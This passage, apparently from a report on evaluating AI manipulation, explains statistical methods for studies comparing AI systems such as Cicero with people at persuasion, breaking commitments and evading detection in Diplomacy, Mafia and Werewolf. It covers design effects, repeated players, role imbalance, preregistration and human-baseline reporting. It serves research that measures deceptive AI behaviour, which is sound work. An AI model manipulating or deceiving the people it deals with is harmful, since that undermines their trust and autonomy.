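The sample-size formula counts independent games, so more observations from the same games can't replace them. The averages of 52.27% for AI and 58.62% for humans come from 111 and 87 transcripts, but those transcripts cover only 35 and 28 games. A day-2 transcript contains all of day 1, so a mafioso who exposed their role on day 1 counts against their group, AI or human, in several transcripts of the same game.

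Players' results within a game are linked too. Two mafiosi win or lose together, and a Diplomacy player can gain a supply centre only by taking it from another player or occupying an unowned one. Messages are linked because the same people write and read them. After one betrayal, the victim may reject the next ten offers, so a single event leads to ten failures.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intracluster correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between groups. If ρ is 0, two attempts in the same game are no more alike than attempts in different games. If ρ is 1, all the attempts in a game have the same outcome and the whole game is worth one observation. For groups of m observations, the design effect is

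1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

In Wongkamjan and colleagues' 24 Diplomacy games, people made about 180 attempts to persuade other people (7.5 per game) and succeeded 21.1% of the time. Cicero made about 560 attempts to persuade people (23.3 per game) and succeeded 10.9% of the time. If every attempt were independent, the 95% interval for the gap between these success rates would be about 4 to 17 points.

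If ρ is 0.05, the design effect for people is 1 + 6.5 × 0.05 = 1.33, so their 180 attempts are equivalent to about 136 independent attempts. For Cicero it is 1 + 22.3 × 0.05 = 2.12, which reduces 560 attempts to about 265. The interval widens to between 2 and 18 points. With a ρ of 0.2, it would run from −1 to 21 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but that range is for groups such as seminar classes, not board games, so ρ has to be estimated from the game records.

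Ignoring such groups can make the standard error much too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

Mixed games recover some of the lost precision. When Cicero and a person try to persuade the same gullible target, both do better, so taking the difference between their results removes much of the target's influence. Miller recommends analysing these paired differences directly. If the paired outcomes have a correlation of r, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 − r. With r = 0.3, 960 games per group would become about 670 pairs.

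### Players who return

Games that share a player are not independent of each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report 69 human seats and mention that some players returned, but they don't report how many different people filled those seats. Sixty-nine people playing once each would be much better evidence about Diplomacy players in general than 23 people playing three times each.

The simple design effect is too small when some people play far more than others. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version that allows for this:

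1 + ρ[(cv² + 1)m − 1]

Here m is the average number of observations per group, and cv is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average. In Cicero's 2022 league, 82 people filled 240 seats, an average of 2.9 each, but 37 people played once and two played 11 times, so cv is about 0.85. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.4 under the simple formula and 1.8 under the adjusted one. The 240 human results would then be equivalent to about 173 independent results under the simple formula and 133 under the adjusted one.

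Each additional game with the same people adds less information. With k groups, the equivalent number of independent observations can never exceed k/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between outcomes of games played by the same group. In the Werewolf study by Xu, Yu and colleagues, 20 teams played 30 games each. If ρ were 0.05, those 600 games would be equivalent to about 245 independent ones. More games with the same teams could not have raised that number above 400, but recruiting more teams would have raised the limit.

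A simple way to handle repeated play is to calculate one success rate per person and compare those rates, giving more weight to people with more games. Rutterford and colleagues describe this kind of analysis for groups in medical trials. If the same players keep meeting, a statistical model with separate terms for the manipulator, the target and the game is better, because a lucky pairing could otherwise look like skill.

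### Uneven roles

In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, people played France 14 times and England 5 times. Each game has one France and one England, so Cicero played France 10 times and England 19 times. France is the easiest country to play, which gave the people an advantage unrelated to skill.

The published averages for each country allow an estimate of this advantage. People averaged 6.7 centres as France and 2.4 as England, while Cicero averaged 7.7 and 3.8. If people played the other five countries equally often, their simple average over all seats is about 3.6 centres, compared with 5.8 for Cicero. Weighting every country equally changes the averages to 3.3 and 6.0. Cicero's lead grows from about 2.3 centres to 2.7, so the uneven roles had hidden about a sixth of it.

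Reweighting makes the overall result less certain, because the five games played as England now count as much as the 14 played as France, and an average over five games is very uncertain. Rotating people through the countries avoids this problem. Persuasion rates need the same balancing across countries, since a country with many neighbours has more chances to find a willing ally.

### Choices made after seeing the results

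Researchers have to decide who counts as a player, which games to exclude and how to divide people by skill. If they decide after seeing the results, they can unintentionally choose whatever favours their expectations. Cicero's place in the top 10% of its league, for example, depended on the minimum number of games a player needed to be counted.

In the Mafia study, researchers could keep or drop the 16 human games that Kao and colleagues excluded, count one or both mafiosi, and stop the transcript after any of four days, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible comparisons. If AI and people were equally easy to catch and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one was statistically significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56). The comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Kao and colleagues published both measures for all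 four days, so readers can check whether a result holds across them.

Researchers who want to run many comparisons can use a stricter standard for each, provided they report all of them. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies such corrections to every comparison between models, including those a researcher might be tempted to leave out. One of its methods is Holm's procedure, which, for 16 comparisons, tests the strongest result at 0.05/16, the next at 0.05/15 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

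Grouping players by skill after seeing their results causes an error that no such correction removes. Suppose 12 equally skilled people each make 20 attempts at persuasion, with a 20% chance of success each time. The top three will average about 31% by luck alone. Researchers who call those three the experts would conclude that an AI with a 25% success rate beats ordinary players and loses to experts, when it is more skilled than all 12.

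Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a manipulation study, the plan should name the main measure of success, the number of games, the entry rule, the reasons for excluding anyone and the cut-offs between skill groups. It should also state which result would count against the expected conclusion. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that none gave concrete conditions of this kind.

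An analysis plan written in advance stops researchers from choosing among rules after seeing what each would show. It doesn't make crowdworkers representative of experts, or make up for having 28 games instead of 960. It is also less convincing for archived games, because the researchers may already have seen the human results. They can still run unplanned analyses if they label the findings exploratory and test them on new games.

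### What studies should report about their people

Missing details about human participants are a problem throughout AI testing. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that most weren't very trustworthy. Many used too few people, or in effect gave people and AI systems different tasks. Their checklist for designing, running and reporting comparisons draws on measurement research in fields such as psychology and economics.

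Human and model scores can easily come from different tasks, as they did on a test of virology skills. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for the test, so Reed and colleagues added some from another source. The experts had to find every correct answer to each question, whereas the model only had to pick one. We therefore can't use the two scores to measure the gap between the model and the experts.

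*STREAM (ChemBio)* has the most detailed requirements that a game study could borrow, although its developers wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Besides the number of people, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them, it asks for:

- any likely bias in recruitment, such as experts who all come from one research group
- human scores with a measure of uncertainty
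- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- the time people were allowed and the time they actually took
- the tools they could use
- how the researchers motivated them, and any signs of poor effort

Researchers who leave out a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

These requirements assume that each person answers questions alone. In a strategic game the other players are part of the test, so a study also has to describe the targets, the roles and any repeated meetings between players. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) adds a useful item, people's experience with the AI system they face. The table combines these items into a short list and fills it in for the Diplomacy games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran.

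| What to report | Example: 24 Diplomacy games with Cicero |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit; no demographic data collected |
| People, games and seats | 24 games and 69 human seats; number of different people not given |
| Skill at the game | Players' own opinions in a survey; no ratings |
| Experience with the AI | First-time and returning opponents of Cicero separated when measuring who spotted it |
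| Targets | The same people, plus copies of Cicero |
| What players knew | That an AI was playing, but not which players it controlled |
| Pay | At least $70 per game; whether winners earned more not stated |
| Time | Usually 14 turns of ten minutes, about three hours in all |
| Roles | France 14 times, England five times |
| Uncertainty | Variation across the 24 games shown for persuasion and broken commitments |
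| Exclusions and advance plan | None described |

The study describes its recruitment, pay and rules well, while many game studies barely mention these details. Its most serious omissions are how many different people played and how skilled they were. Without this information, readers can't calculate the right design effect or tell whether Cicero was less persuasive than average hobbyists or than very good ones.

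Full reporting doesn't make two studies comparable. NTI (2026), writing about biological tests, points out that reporting can reveal differences in procedure but can't establish that two methods measure the same thing. If one well-documented study measured how well players escape detection in Mafia and another measured persuasion in Diplomacy, their results would not be on the same scale.

### A few experts or a large crowd

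Experts cost far more than other players. At $70 a seat, Wongkamjan and colleagues paid at least $4,830 for about 207 hours of play. In an invented example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, scientists earn $200 an hour plus bonuses. At that rate, the same hours would cost over $41,000 before bonuses. Real projects can cost much more. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal contracts that law students labelled and experienced lawyers reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract.

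The expense can be worthwhile because a larger sample doesn't correct for recruiting the wrong people. In the earlier invented example, an AI succeeds in 18% of its persuasion attempts, novices in 12% and experts in 25%, so the AI trails experts by 7 points. A study of 10,000 novices would measure the AI's 6-point lead over novices very precisely, but anyone who took that as a result about experts would be wrong by 13 points.

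Twelve experts making 25 attempts each would give a much better answer. With a ρ of 0.05, their 300 attempts would carry as much information as about 136 independent ones, and the standard error of their success rate would be 3.7 points. That is too large to settle a close comparison, but far smaller than the 13-point error from using novices.

One expert who reliably does better can be enough to disprove the claim that an AI manipulates better than any human. If the expert succeeds 35% of the time and the AI 18%, about 100 independent attempts on each side would show the difference. Researchers should choose the expert by past results, not by results in the study itself.

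To estimate how well experts do on average, researchers need more of them, preferably from different clubs or websites, because twelve members of the same club may have taught one another the same tricks.

A large crowd is more useful when the question is about the public, especially the public as targets of manipulation. If a form of manipulation works on one person in 100, a study with 12 targets has an 89% chance of missing it, compared with less than 1% for a study with 500.
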